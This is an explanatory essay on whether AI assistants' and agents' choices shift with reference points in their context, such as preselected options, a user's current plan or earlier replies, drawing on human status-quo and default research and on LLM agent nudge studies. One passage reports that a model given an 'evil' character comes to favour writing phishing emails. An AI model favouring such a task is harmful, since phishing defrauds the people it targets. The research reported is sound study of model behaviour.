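# Whether AI assistants' choices depend on conversation context as a reference point

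## What does it mean for a choice to depend on a reference point?

Reference dependence is the tendency to judge an option against a starting point, such as what one already owns or chose before, so that the choice can change when only the starting point does. *Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) recounts a well-known case from car insurance. Drivers in Pennsylvania started with a full right to sue after an accident and could give up part of it for a lower premium; 75% kept the full right. Drivers in New Jersey started with a reduced right and could pay more for the full one; 20% did. The comparison is not a clean experiment because these were different people in different states, but it seems unlikely that their preferences about the right to sue differed enough to explain the gap.

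The same question arises for AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which people use to compare products, book travel and fill in forms. An assistant is a language model, a trained system that takes a sequence of text and gives probabilities for what comes next. Its developer has trained it further and set it up to converse with users and act for them. Its context is the text it has available when it produces an answer, including instructions, the conversation so far, documents and stored notes. If that context mentions that the user is already on phone plan B, or includes a web form with plan B ticked, does the assistant lean toward plan B for that reason alone? The tools for answering this come from the study of human choice, and most of them are simple.

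### The menu and the reference point

Textbook economics assumes that a choice depends only on the menu, the set of options open to the chooser. The option chosen from menu A is written c(A). The chooser ranks the options and takes the highest-ranked one available. *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) explains that, under this model, only features relevant to the chooser's preferences can influence the decision, so the order and labels of the options should not matter.

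Salant and Rubinstein (2008) write the choice from a menu A as c(A, f), where f is a "frame", meaning observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but still affects the choice. An online shop's preselected option can be a frame, and so can the order of names on a ballot. A reference point r is the option or level against which the chooser judges the others, and treating it as a frame gives c(A, r). The reference point matters if c(A, r) and c(A, r′) differ for some menu A and some pair of reference points r and r′. People and language models do not always answer the same question the same way, so in practice the test is whether the probability of choosing an option from A changes when r changes.

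One of Salant and Rubinstein's examples shows that a simple rule can make a choice depend on a reference point, which here is the default option. Each option has a value, and the default gets a bonus. The chooser keeps the default if its value plus the bonus is at least as high as the value of every rival, and otherwise takes the most valuable option. Suppose three hotels have values of 10, 9 and 6, and the bonus is 2. With no default, the chooser takes the first hotel. If the second hotel is the default, it scores 11, so the chooser keeps it. If the third is the default, it scores only 8, so the chooser takes the first. The default can therefore change the choice only if its value is within 2 of the best option's.

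Salant and Rubinstein point out a problem with the definition of a frame, which is that the extra information is sometimes relevant to the choice. In their example, a matchmaker picks different husbands for different women from the same set of men. This isn't a framing effect, because a match with a different woman is a different outcome. Likewise, an assistant that recommends a user's current phone plan because cancelling it would incur a fee is comparing costs. A change of choice shows reference dependence in the interesting sense only if the thing that changed gave the chooser no good reason to choose differently.

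### Loss aversion

The most influential explanation of why a starting point matters comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) argued that people normally think of small outcomes as gains and losses from a neutral point, such as the status quo, rather than as states of total wealth. *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1991) applied the idea to choices that involve no risk. Its central assumption is loss aversion, which means that losses and disadvantages weigh more heavily than gains and advantages.

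Suppose a mug and a pen are each worth 1 to a chooser, and a loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. Someone who holds the mug and considers swapping it for the pen would gain 1 and lose 2.25, a total of −1.25. Keeping the mug scores 0, so they refuse. Someone who holds the pen refuses to swap it for the mug for the same reason. Someone who holds neither and can take one gains 1 either way, so they are indifferent. All three have the same options and the same tastes, and their choices differ only because they started with different things.

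The starting point stops mattering when one item is worth much more than the other. With the same numbers, the mug holder will swap once the pen is worth more than 2.25 times the mug, and the pen holder will swap once the pen is worth less than 1/2.25, or about 0.44, of the mug. Between 0.44 and 2.25, each keeps what they have. Outside that range, everyone ends up with the better item. Reference dependence should therefore appear mostly when the options are close in value, and a test that compares a good option with a terrible one will tend to miss it.

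The width of that range depends on the model. The survey *Reference-Dependent Preferences* (O'Donoghue and Sprenger, 2018) includes a version in which the chooser also counts the plain worth of the items, apart from any feeling of gain or loss. If η is the importance of gains and losses relative to plain worth, and λ is the loss weight, a mug holder swaps when the pen is worth at least (1 + ηλ)/(1 + η) times the mug. With η = 1 and λ = 2.25, that comes to 1.625. The same loss weight therefore produces a weaker attachment to the mug than it would if only gains and losses counted, so we can't infer a loss weight directly from the share of people who refuse to trade.

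Loss aversion also differs from the simple bonus, which only pulls people toward the reference option. Under loss aversion, moving the reference point changes which features of every option count as losses, so it can also change how people rank two other options. Dean (2008), in *Status Quo Bias in Large and Small Choice Sets*, found a similar effect when experimental subjects chose between lotteries. In small menus, a somewhat risky status quo led some people to choose a much riskier lottery. In large menus, they kept the status quo, which Dean attributes to avoidance of a hard decision. Being unable to rank the options is another reason to keep the status quo. An experimenter who records only whether people kept the reference option would miss the small-menu result.

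In most of the early work, the reference point is whatever the person currently has. *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) proposes instead that it is what the person recently expected to get. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and receives $50,000 feels a loss, even if $50,000 is a large gain on what they already have. The two views are hard to separate in the laboratory, since people who have just received a mug usually expect to keep it. They differ more clearly for merchants, who own their stock but expect to sell it, and so do not feel a sale as a loss. On Kőszegi and Rabin's account, the reluctance to part with goods should disappear among people who expect to trade.

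### Four effects and two lookalikes

Dean notes that researchers have used "status quo" in different studies to mean the option a person chose before, the one they own, the default, or the one they expect. A single option is often all of these at once, but when it isn't, it helps to have a separate name for each.

A default is the option that takes effect, or stays selected, unless the chooser changes it. A default effect occurs when choosers pick an option more often because it is the default. Status quo bias occurs when they pick an option more often because someone describes it as the current state of affairs. For example, a household's contract on a standard electricity tariff is about to end, and the supplier sends a form with the green tariff already ticked. A default effect would favour the green tariff, which is the default, while status quo bias would favour the standard tariff,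 which is the status quo. If the supplier instead sends a blank form and requires an answer, there is no default, but the standard tariff is still the status quo.

The endowment effect is the tendency to ask more to give up a thing than one would pay to get it. It can occur without a preselected option or a list of options. The economist Richard Thaler coined the term around an anecdote, retold by O'Donoghue and Sprenger, about a Mr. R who bought wine for about $5 a bottle and later turned down $100 a bottle for it, though he had never paid more than $35 for a bottle. In the standard experiment, some participants receive a mug and name a selling price, while others name a buying price. Owning a mug makes a seller slightly richer than a buyer, so experimenters add a group of "choosers", who own nothing and say how much money they would accept instead of a mug. Sellers still ask for more than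 choosers do, even though both groups face the same final outcomes, a mug or some cash.

A framing effect is a change of choice caused by describing the same outcomes in other words. If the household prefers the green tariff when the leaflet describes it as "90% renewable" and rejects it when the leaflet reads "10% fossil", that is a framing effect, with nothing ticked and nothing owned. The best-known examples use gambles worded as gains or as losses. (Salant and Rubinstein's "frame" is broader, since it also takes in defaults and list order.)

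In actual questionnaires, the effect of a reference point is harder to separate from the effect of wording. In one of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's problems, respondents decide how a safety commission should divide its budget. In the neutral version, an option reads "Allocate 70% to auto safety and 30% to highway safety." When that split is the status quo, the option becomes "Maintain present budget amounts for the programs", and the others become instructions to decrease one program and raise the other. The wording of every option changes along with the status quo, so some people may keep the present budget because they dislike the word "decrease".

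Two further effects are easy to confuse with reference dependence. One is anchoring, in which a number people have just seen shifts their estimate toward it. In one study that Xiao and colleagues cite, participants first reported digits from their social security numbers, and those with higher numbers were willing to pay more for a bottle of wine, though later researchers have challenged the finding. Those digits were neither a default nor a current state of affairs, but sometimes an anchor is also the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked people to play a water commissioner in a drought and told them how much the previous commissioner had given the town. When that figure was 100,000 acre-feet, the average allocation was 153,000; when it was 200,000, the average was 183,000; and when it was 300,000, the average was 200,000. We can't tell from this design whether participants stuck with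 an existing policy or merely drifted toward the last number they had read.

Order effects, where people choose an option because it is listed first, can also look like dependence on a reference point. Samuelson and Zeckhauser varied the order of options in their neutral versions, but always listed the status quo first in the status quo versions. Someone who always picked the first option, whatever it was, would have chosen the status quo every time in those versions and so appeared to have status quo bias.

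### How strong the effects are in people

Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave their questionnaire to 486 students, most of them in the first year of an MBA. The decisions were hypothetical, and nobody earned money from them. Each student saw one version of each question, either a neutral version or one in which a particular option was the status quo. One question asked how to invest an inheritance and offered four choices. In the neutral version, 32% of students chose municipal bonds, compared with 47% when the inheritance was already in municipal bonds and 21% when it was in something else. Of the 24 options in the four-choice questions, 17 followed the same pattern, with students choosing them most often when they were the status quo and least often when another option was.

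Two straight lines, fitted to the pooled results from all the questions, relate an option's share of choices to its neutral share, meaning the share it gets when no option is presented as the status quo. When the option is the status quo, its share is about 0.17 plus 0.83 times its neutral share. When it is an alternative to the status quo, its share is about 0.83 times its neutral share. An option that would split the vote evenly with a rival therefore wins by about 59 to 41 when it is the status quo. An option with a neutral share of 10% rises to about 25%, while one with a neutral share of 90% rises only to about 92%. This is roughly the pattern we would expect from loss aversion, with the largest shifts where preferences are weak, but many other explanations would also fit these lines.

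The individual results were less reliable than the overall pattern. The 47% for municipal bonds is 9 students out of 19. Xiao and colleagues calculated that the original tests had on average only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size they reported. They repeated four of the questions with American participants recruited online (311 in one round and 316 in a second) and randomised the order of the options, which deals with the top-box problem. They found status quo bias in the budget, investment and job questions, but little or none in a question about the colour of a new car.

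Xiao and colleagues point out that changing the colour of a car on order costs nothing and carries no uncertainty, while moving to a job at another college plausibly means moving house and leaving friends, whether or not the question mentions it. If that explains why the car question gave a different result, part of what looks like bias in the other questions is a sensible guess about the drawbacks of switching. Such guesses are unlikely to explain all of the bias, since it also appears in the investment question, which states that the costs of any change are insignificant.

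There is much more data on defaults. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared an opt-out rule, under which people get the option unless they decline it, with an opt-in rule, under which they must ask for it. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, which is large by the standards of psychology. In studies with a yes-or-no choice, the opt-out rule raised uptake by about 27 percentage points. But the effect varied widely. It was significantly positive in 46 datasets, not significant in 10, and significantly negative in 2.

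Jachimowicz and colleagues examined three channels that might explain this variation. People may take a default as advice from whoever designed the form (endorsement), leave it alone because that takes less effort than changing it (ease), or treat the preselected option as something they already have (endowment). Two coders rated how likely each study's design was to trigger each channel. Defaults had larger effects where endorsement or endowment was stronger, while ease made no detectable difference. The ratings are rough, and few of the studies had varied ease systematically, so the null result for ease means little. The endorsement result matters more, because if people follow a default as good advice, they are treating it as information, and Salant and Rubinstein's warning about relevant information applies.

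The 27-point average compares one default with the opposite default, never with a form that has no default, so it can't show how much of the effect comes from each. In a donation study described in *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), 82% of people chose to donate when donating was the default and 42% did when not donating was the default, a gap of 40 points. The study also had a neutral condition in which people had to make an active choice, and 79% donated. A default's net pull is the change from this neutral baseline in the probability of choosing the default option. The default to donate had a net pull of 3 points, and the default not to donate had a net pull of 37, since refusals rose from 21% to 58%. Almost the whole gap therefore came from the default not to donate.

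People also show these effects in conversation with a chatbot. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), 1,648 people worked through classic decision problems with a chatbot, including the budget, investment and job questions from 1988, and showed both framing effects and status quo bias. A mentally demanding dialogue beforehand made the biases stronger in some of the problems. Whether a chatbot's own choices show the same effects is a separate question.

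### The basic test

To test whether an assistant's choices depend on a reference point, researchers can use the 1988 design almost unchanged. They keep the menu fixed and change only the cue, such as the tick in a box or a sentence about what the user has now. They give the cue to each option in turn and compare the results with a baseline in which no option has it, which makes five versions of the question for a menu of four options. The order of the options should vary independently of the cue, so that a preference for the first item on a list is not mistaken for a default effect.

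Suppose an assistant has to pick between two hotels, and at baseline it picks the Alder in 70% of runs and the Birch in 30%. With the Alder preselected on the booking page, it picks the Alder in 90% of runs. With the Birch preselected, it picks the Birch in 45%. Preselection therefore raises the Alder's share by 20 percentage points and the Birch's by 15. An experimenter who preselected only the Alder and skipped the baseline would see the assistant accept the default in 90% of runs and might conclude that it nearly always follows defaults, when it picks the Alder in most runs anyway. Running the baseline but still preselecting only the Alder would be a less serious mistake, but the experimenter wouldn't know whether preselection affects hotels in general or just the Alder.

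The numbers still don't show how the assistant interpreted the tick. The user might have chosen the preselected hotel yesterday, or the website's owner might want to fill it. In the first case, an assistant that leans toward that hotel may be serving its user well. A careful experimenter therefore states in the question that the preselection was random and that changing it is free, then checks whether the assistant still favors the preselected hotel.

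## What can be a reference point for a system with no memory between calls?

The language model behind an assistant is stateless, meaning that it has information from earlier calls only if the application sends it again as context. A person who has been on phone plan B for two years remembers that when the contract runs out, but the plan can affect the model's answer only if someone includes it in the text.

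### What happens when a user sends a tenth message

Suppose a user has sent nine messages, received nine replies, and now sends a tenth message. The application sends the model the developer's instructions, all eighteen earlier messages and the new one. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on the Claude models, describes the interface as stateless and tells programmers to send the full history every time.

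Software then joins the pieces into one sequence, with markers to show whose turn each piece belongs to. *ELF* (2026), a paper on language models that interpret heart recordings, reproduces the templates for some small open models. One marker opens the instructions, others open the alternating user and assistant turns, and a final marker after the newest message opens the assistant's next turn. The markers are the same whether the model produced an earlier reply or somebody typed it into the assistant's slot.

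The model processes this sequence as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one, adds it to the end and repeats the computation until the reply is complete. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, points out that an operator could pause the process between two tokens for any length of time without affecting the output. The application then saves the text of the reply, but the model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns text into probabilities, do not change. When the user writes an eleventh message, the application sends all 21 messages, including the ten earlier replies, and the model processes them from the beginning.

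A company may later use the conversation as training data, but that takes weeks or months. Until then, as *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) explains, a conversation influences only its own continuation. If an assistant tells a user that it has learned a lot from their conversation, this can be true only for the rest of that conversation.

*Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (2024) expresses the same idea as a formula, in which a reply is a random draw from a distribution that depends on fixed parameters and a context. For choices, we can write the probability of picking option x as P(x | A, h; θ), where A is the menu, h is everything else in the context and θ stands for the parameters. The reference point r from the notation c(A, r) then has to be somewhere in h or θ. Since θ is the same in every conversation with a given model, a difference between two conversations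 in the choice probabilities for one menu has to come from h. (Some products switch between models in the middle of a conversation, which changes θ as well.)

### Why caching is not memory

Reprocessing the whole conversation for every message would be wasteful, so companies store the "keys" and "values" that the model computes for each token. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that keys index the kind of information at a token's position, and values carry the information itself. When the model processes later tokens, it matches them against the keys and draws on the corresponding values.

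According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the system checks whether it has already stored the results for the beginning of a new request. If it has, it reuses them. Otherwise, it processes everything and stores the results for next time. In a ten-turn conversation with an earlier generation of models, caching cut the wait for the first token from about 10 seconds to about 2.5, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude*.

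These stored numbers depend only on the text and the parameters, though they look a bit like a memory of the conversation. If a provider deletes them, the same model can rebuild them from the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin note that the rebuilt version differs only by rounding errors, which they think are too small to change its content. Anthropic normally keeps a cache entry for five minutes, or for an hour at extra cost, so a user who returns the next morning waits longer while the model recomputes the numbers, but the model has the same basis for its answer.

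Anthropic is also testing "message threads", which store a conversation on its servers so that programmers only need to send new messages. A thread expires five minutes after its last request. The model's replies still depend on the stored transcript.

### What else goes into the context

Most users see only their own messages and the replies, but the conversation starts with the developer's instructions, usually called the system prompt. On recent Claude models, a developer can also add an instruction partway through a conversation, with the same authority as the original ones. A phone company could use this to add a customer's current plan after they log in, and the customer might never know that the assistant had it.

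Models can process only a limited amount of text, so an application may replace the older part of a long conversation with a summary. This can unintentionally change a reference point. Suppose a user wrote, "I'm on plan B, but only because the shop had run out of the others." A summary might shorten this to "Current plan: B", which keeps the status quo but omits the reason to ignore it.

Saved-memory features store notes outside the model and copy some of them into later conversations. In the design in *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow*, one component, the Reasoner, writes its current beliefs to a store, and another, the Talker, fetches the latest ones when it replies to the user. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, likewise sends its model a project's background material, the earlier messages and the results of its actions, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide. A product can therefore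 have a memory even though its model has none. For example, a plan that the user mentioned in March can influence a recommendation in June if the software saved it and puts it back into the context.

### Where the reference point could be

The most obvious source of a reference point is the current question. "Should I take plan A or plan B?" only names two options, while "Should I stay on plan B or switch to plan A?" also identifies plan B as the user's current plan. Earlier turns can also provide a reference point, since the user may have mentioned what they have now or the assistant may have already recommended something. Stored notes and system prompts can provide one from outside the visible conversation.

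Training can also supply a reference level that doesn't appear in the context. For example, a model might treat a rent of $900 as cheap because most rents in its training data were higher. Training also determines how strongly a model responds to words such as "current" and "selected". But a fact about a particular user, such as their phone plan, normally has to come from the context.

A context can contain several possible reference points at once, and an old one remains there after the user replaces it. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models conversations in which a user revised a preference, for instance from gluten-free to Mediterranean meals, and then asked for the current one. When the old preference came up again shortly before the question, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B answered with it in 75.5% to 94.5% of conversations. Some of those repeat mentions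 could be read as the user returning to the old preference. When the mention was clearly labelled as history, the rate fell to 25.5%, which is still high for a preference the user had explicitly withdrawn.

In a separate test, Guo and colleagues kept the messages identical but moved the historical mention closer to the question. Qwen's rate of outdated answers rose from 14.8% to 36.7%, while OpenAI's larger GPT-4o gave none in either arrangement. Much newer models had trouble when the history was long and complicated. After 2,048 operations in warehouse and software logs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 18. Both got all 40 right when given only the final state.

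Each question had a correct answer, so these errors are factual and do not show that old information changes what a model favours. Four reasoning models found the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 cases involving purchasing and scheduling decisions under revised constraints. Still, for an experimenter who wants to remove a reference point, deleting it from the transcript is more reliable than adding a sentence to say that it no longer applies.

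### An empty context is a starting condition

A model's choices in a fresh conversation still depend on the wording of the question, usually on a system prompt, and always on training. Beckmann and Butlin describe how developers train a model toward one character, the helpful assistant, which it then adopts by default. They also report work by Gilg and colleagues, who found a pattern of internal activity that tracks how much a model favours a task. With the default assistant, the pattern is strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email. When the model adopts an "evil" character, the pattern becomes strong for phishing. Choices made in an empty context therefore reflect the default character's preferences, not preferences free of all influence. The default character's preferences are still important because most users will meet that character.

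Leaving something out can also be informative. A user who asks which phone plan to take without mentioning a current one is probably a new customer, for whom different advice may be sensible. A baseline is still necessary, but it needs to match the test in everything except the cue. If the cue appears in the middle of a conversation about a phone bill, the best comparison is the same conversation without the cue, and an empty context is a useful second one.

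### The same question after three transcripts

Suppose plan A costs $30 a month and includes 20 GB of data, while plan B costs $36 and includes 40 GB. Three users end their conversations with the same message, in which they describe both plans and ask which to choose.

Three conversations with the same model parameters end with the same message. In the first, the user has asked only for a pasta recipe, and the model picks plan B with a probability of 40%. In the second, the user has complained about a late bill and mentioned being on plan B, and the probability is 55%. In the third, the assistant has already recommended plan B in a short paragraph, and the probability is 80%. The increases of 15 and 40 percentage points over the first conversation must come from the earlier text.

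Neither difference yet shows reference dependence in the interesting sense. The second user may have picked plan B because they need the data, and switching may be a nuisance. An experimenter could test for this by adding to all three conversations that switching is free and that any current plan was assigned at random. If the second user's 55% then fell back to 40%, the model had probably been treating the current plan as information. If it stayed at 55%, that would look much more like status quo bias. The third conversation is harder to interpret because the earlier recommendation gives the model arguments for plan B as well as showing that the assistant once chose it.

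If the experimenter had typed both sides of the third conversation into a file instead of holding it with the model, the probability would still be 80%, because the model would receive the same sequence of tokens.

### A past that experimenters can hide, edit or invent

Experiments on people, such as Samuelson and Zeckhauser's, often give different versions of a question to different groups, because someone who has answered one version may remember it when answering another. An experimenter can give every version to the same model from the same starting state, as many times as the budget allows, without one run affecting the next.

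Experimenters can also edit the conversation history. Deleting a turn hides it completely from the model. Replacing "plan B" with "plan A" in one sentence changes the user's status quo without changing the rest of the conversation. Anthropic tells programmers that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude. Its guide also shows how to write the start of a reply for the model. In its example, the programmer supplies "The answer is (" and the model adds a single letter. With these tools, researchers can test whether a model sticks to an earlier answer only when that answer is visible. The same test on a person would require making them forget that answer and nothing else.

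An invented reply may not resemble what the model would have written, and the mismatch could affect the result, so it is safer to change a few words in a real transcript. A thousand runs of one model are like a thousand answers from one person, and they provide little evidence about other models. In a consumer product, the experimenter may not be able to see the system prompt or saved notes, so a new chat may still contain information from earlier ones.

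### One continuous conversation against many fresh ones

*When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two conditions directly. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini the same series of questions, including "If you had a recurring fear, what would it be?" In half of the 200 sessions, they asked the questions one after another in a single conversation. In the other half, they asked each question in a new chat, repeating the same opening instructions. They switched off memory and personalisation, and varied the opening instructions, which set up either a therapy session or an interview for an article or memoir, in a warm or neutral tone.

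The experiment measured the number of recurring themes in the answers, such as punishment, constraint or fear of replacement. It involved no choice between options, so it is evidence about the influence of a transcript in general and only indirectly about reference points.

Across whole sessions, the transcript made little difference on average. The continuous sessions scored 0.13 standard deviations higher than the fresh chats (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.41), and the fresh chats retained 96.4% of the themes. The data rule out an average effect as large as half a standard deviation, but not one of 0.3. The effect varied in size and direction between products, mainly because of Grok.

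First answers averaged 2.33 themes in both conditions. Khadangi and colleagues take this as evidence that the themes are available before any history accumulates, which seems right. But the exact match between the conditions adds no further evidence, because there was no earlier transcript to remove at the first question, so both groups of models received the same text.

The trend over the first ten questions is more informative. The number of themes rose by 0.044 per question in the continuous conversations and fell by 0.037 per question in the fresh chats. Nothing can accumulate across separate chats, so the later questions must have drawn out fewer themes. The difference between the two trends, about 0.081 themes per question, is the effect of the transcript, and it adds up to roughly 0.7 themes between the first question and the tenth. Testing only the opening of a conversation would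 have missed this effect.

A gap also appeared at the eleventh question, where fresh chats produced 75.2% as many themes as continuous ones. But that question asked which themes kept repeating in "the earlier conversation", which the fresh chats didn't have, so the gap is hard to interpret.

The opening instructions affected the score more than the transcript did. Setting up a therapy session instead of an interview raised the score by 0.50 standard deviations. The fresh chats also included those instructions, so their context was not empty even though they had no history.

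In a second experiment, Khadangi and colleagues left the transcript in place and told the models partway through to answer as if they had no access to it. The number of themes then fell by 0.67 per answer within those sessions, but total scores did not differ reliably from those in uninterrupted sessions. An instruction to forget adds to the context and has its own effects, so it can't substitute for deleting the text.

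### Can such a system have a status quo?

One answer is that nothing can, because the system has no possessions to lose. A model that recommends leaving plan B gives up nothing, unlike someone who trades away a mug. The plan belongs to the user, who pays the bills and would have to put up with a worse connection. If the assistant favors plan B, it may be serving the user's interests, or it may simply be repeating a name from the text.

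The other answer is that a record in the context can affect a choice in the same way as a possession. The definition of reference dependence doesn't mention ownership or feelings, and the human evidence also supports this answer. The inheritance in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questionnaire was imaginary, but a sentence about how it was invested was enough to shift the students' choices.

The second answer seems right about choice, while the first raises a fair question about why a model would choose this way. The two answers also suggest different tests. If a model merely repeats the name of the current plan, mentioning that plan should make the model more likely to choose it without changing how it ranks the others. If the model compares other plans with the current one, as in loss aversion, changing the current plan can also change how it ranks two others.

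Philosophers disagree about what a user is talking to, and so about whose status quo would be the reference point. The model itself is one candidate, but the same model serves everyone and doesn't change during a conversation, so it can't be "on plan B" with one user and "on plan A" with another. The hardware doesn't fit well either, because, as Beckmann and Butlin point out, one conversation can pass through several data centres and a single chip can handle many conversations at once.

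The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to virtual entities tied to conversation-based memory threads. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates his view with an online shopping cart, which is a single cart even though it exists on many machines. If Chalmers is right, the conversation's record helps make the assistant what it is, so a status quo written there belongs to the assistant as much as anything could.

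Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, denies that anything persists through the conversation. As Beckmann and Butlin recount his argument, each step is processed separately and connected to the next only by the transcript and the similarity of the parameters, so the lasting conversation partner is an illusion. They reply that the internal connections are much richer. They cite a case in which Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "grab it", and a representation of "rabbit" was active before the line began and shaped the words that led up to it.

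For experiments on choice, the disagreement matters mostly when a reference point is not written down. Suppose a product switches to a different model halfway through a reply. The new model gets the transcript, so a note that reads "current plan: B" carries over. An unwritten plan to end on the word "rabbit" may be lost, because the new model has to work out its own continuation. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains two minds in succession, while Chalmers would count one continuing thread. Even on Birch's view, the note can influence the next answer, whether or not it belongs to anyone.

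Shanahan thinks we don't have to settle on one candidate, since "I" can refer to the model in one sentence and to the conversation in the next. He adds that a self confined to one conversation is a text plus a program, so anyone can copy it and alter the copy. An experimenter could duplicate a conversation at the ninth message, change "plan B" to "plan A" in the duplicate, and send the same tenth message to both. Each conversation would then have its own status quo, and we would have no more reason to treat one as the original assistant's than the other.

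## Do AI agents accept the option that is already selected?

Preselecting an option is one of the simplest ways to put a reference point into a context, since it takes only a ticked box in a web form or a line of text. Agents are assistants that take actions in steps, such as browsing, clicking or buying. They often work in shops and forms that companies designed to steer human customers, so preselected options also matter commercially. In most experiments so far, agents ended up with an option much more often when it was preselected. But the size of the effect varies greatly between models, and for some of them rewording a single sentence removes it.

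### The basket game

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, tested eight language models on a game that the psychologists Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths had designed for people. Each round shows a table with baskets as columns and types of prize as rows. The player can see how many points each type of prize is worth, but the number of prizes of each type in each basket is hidden in a box. That number ranges from 0 to 10 and averages 5. The player loses 2 points for each box they uncover. After uncovering as many as they like, they pick a basket and earn the value of its prizes minus the points lost. The point values of the prize types always add up to 30, so a random pick earns 150 points on average. The best possible strategy earns about 184.

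In half of the rounds, the game offers the player one basket before they have uncovered anything. The player can accept it and finish the round, or decline it and play on as usual. The offered basket is always the one with the most prizes in total. The researchers also know which basket that is in the other rounds, so those rounds provide a baseline.

People chose this basket in 51% of rounds without the offer and 88% with it. Without the offer, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini chose it about as often as people did, but with the offer they chose it 100% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 33% to 99%. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro matched people with the offer, at about 90%.

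The match is superficial for Gemini. Unless the researchers first showed it rounds that people had played, it declined every offer, played on, and then usually picked the basket it had just declined. The percentages count only the final choice, so picking the basket this way counts the same as accepting the offer at the start.

The offer is also not quite a default in the usual sense, because the agent has to answer yes or no, and nothing stays selected if it does nothing. The instructions call the basket "recommended" and explain, correctly, that it pays the most when all prizes are equally valuable, so an agent that accepts may be taking advice.

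### When the offered basket is not the best one

The preselected option was good advice on average. Four of the models apparently accepted it every time, and each earned 179.5 points per round, compared with between 143 and 163 without the offer. People earned 175 with the offer, slightly less than those four models, although the difference could be chance. Accepting every offer is therefore not in itself a sign of poor judgement.

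But the basket with the most prizes is not always the most valuable. Suppose prize A is worth 23 points and prize B is worth 7. A basket with four As and eight Bs holds 12 prizes worth 148 points, while one with seven As and three Bs holds only 10 prizes worth 182 points. The game would offer the first basket, and a player who accepted it would earn 34 fewer points than with the second.

Cherep and colleagues found that most models accepted the offered basket as readily when it was not the best as when it was. This shows that their acceptance did not depend on the basket's actual value. It is weaker evidence of a fault than it first appears, because the contents were hidden when the offer was made and nobody could know whether it was good without paying to look. People also accepted good and bad offers at equal rates, though they accepted fewer of both than the models did.

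Players could see how unequal the prizes were. If two prizes are worth 15 points each, the offered basket is certain to be the best, so a careful player would accept it. If they are worth 29 and 1, the total number of prizes is a poor guide to a basket's value, so a careful player would pay to check. Comparing how often players accept in these two situations would be a better test of judgement.

Another part of the study gives clearer evidence that agents follow cues too readily. In this part, the game suggested a random basket and uncovered its largest number for free. When the suggestion came at the start of the round, people took it 37% of the time, while the models took it 62% to 99% of the time. This time, following the cue didn't improve the models' scores. Without a suggestion, GPT-4o and people both earned 171 points. With an early suggestion, people earned 172, but no model earned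 more than 159. A suggestion isn't a default, but this result makes it less likely that the models accepted the default basket because they had worked out that it was good value.

### Reasoning and its cost

The published version of the study, *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026), extended the test to fourteen models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. Several of the newer models use a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. With the offer present, GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not differ significantly from people. But a reasoning mode did not guarantee this result, since o3-mini and GPT-5 Mini also reason and chose the default basket 100% and 99% of the time.

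Cherep and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning within the same model, because different models also differ in size and training. GPT-5 chose the default basket 99% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting, and less often as the setting rose. At the medium setting, all three models compared (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) chose it less often than people did. Choosing the default less often isn't necessarily an improvement, because anyone who declines a good default has to pay to find a better basket.

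Reasoning also made the agents much more expensive to run. In the rounds with a default, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much on low effort as on minimal effort, and more than 100 times as much on medium. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much with the offer present as without it, even though accepting an offer is the quickest way to finish a round. The researchers suggest that the model may have used the extra text to evaluate the offer. Cheaper remedies, such as asking models to think step by step or showing them twelve rounds that people had played, did not work as well. They changed some of the models' habits, but most models were still more sensitive to the cues than people were.

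The companies that run agents choose the reasoning setting. For an agent that makes thousands of small purchases a day, they will probably choose a cheap one, where GPT-5 accepted almost every default.

### A grocery shop with one product already selected

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had agents use a web browser to buy groceries for a meal with the user's friends. The shop had six categories, such as milk, bread and pasta, with two products in each. In the default condition, one product in each category was already selected when the page opened. Agents could change any selection and review the basket before confirming the purchase.

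The study ran 3,600 agents on six models, a larger and a smaller one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Half of the agents ran with reasoning off and half with it set high. In the default condition, the researchers preselected one product of each pair for half of the agents and the other product for the rest. They also randomized the order of the products on the page.

At baseline, agents chose the target product, the one that would be preselected in the other condition, about 50% of the time. Rotating which product was the target guarantees this figure, even if agents have strong preferences. If every agent preferred the same loaf of bread, for example, that loaf would be the target in half of the runs and its rival in the other half. Any departure from 50% is therefore easy to interpret.

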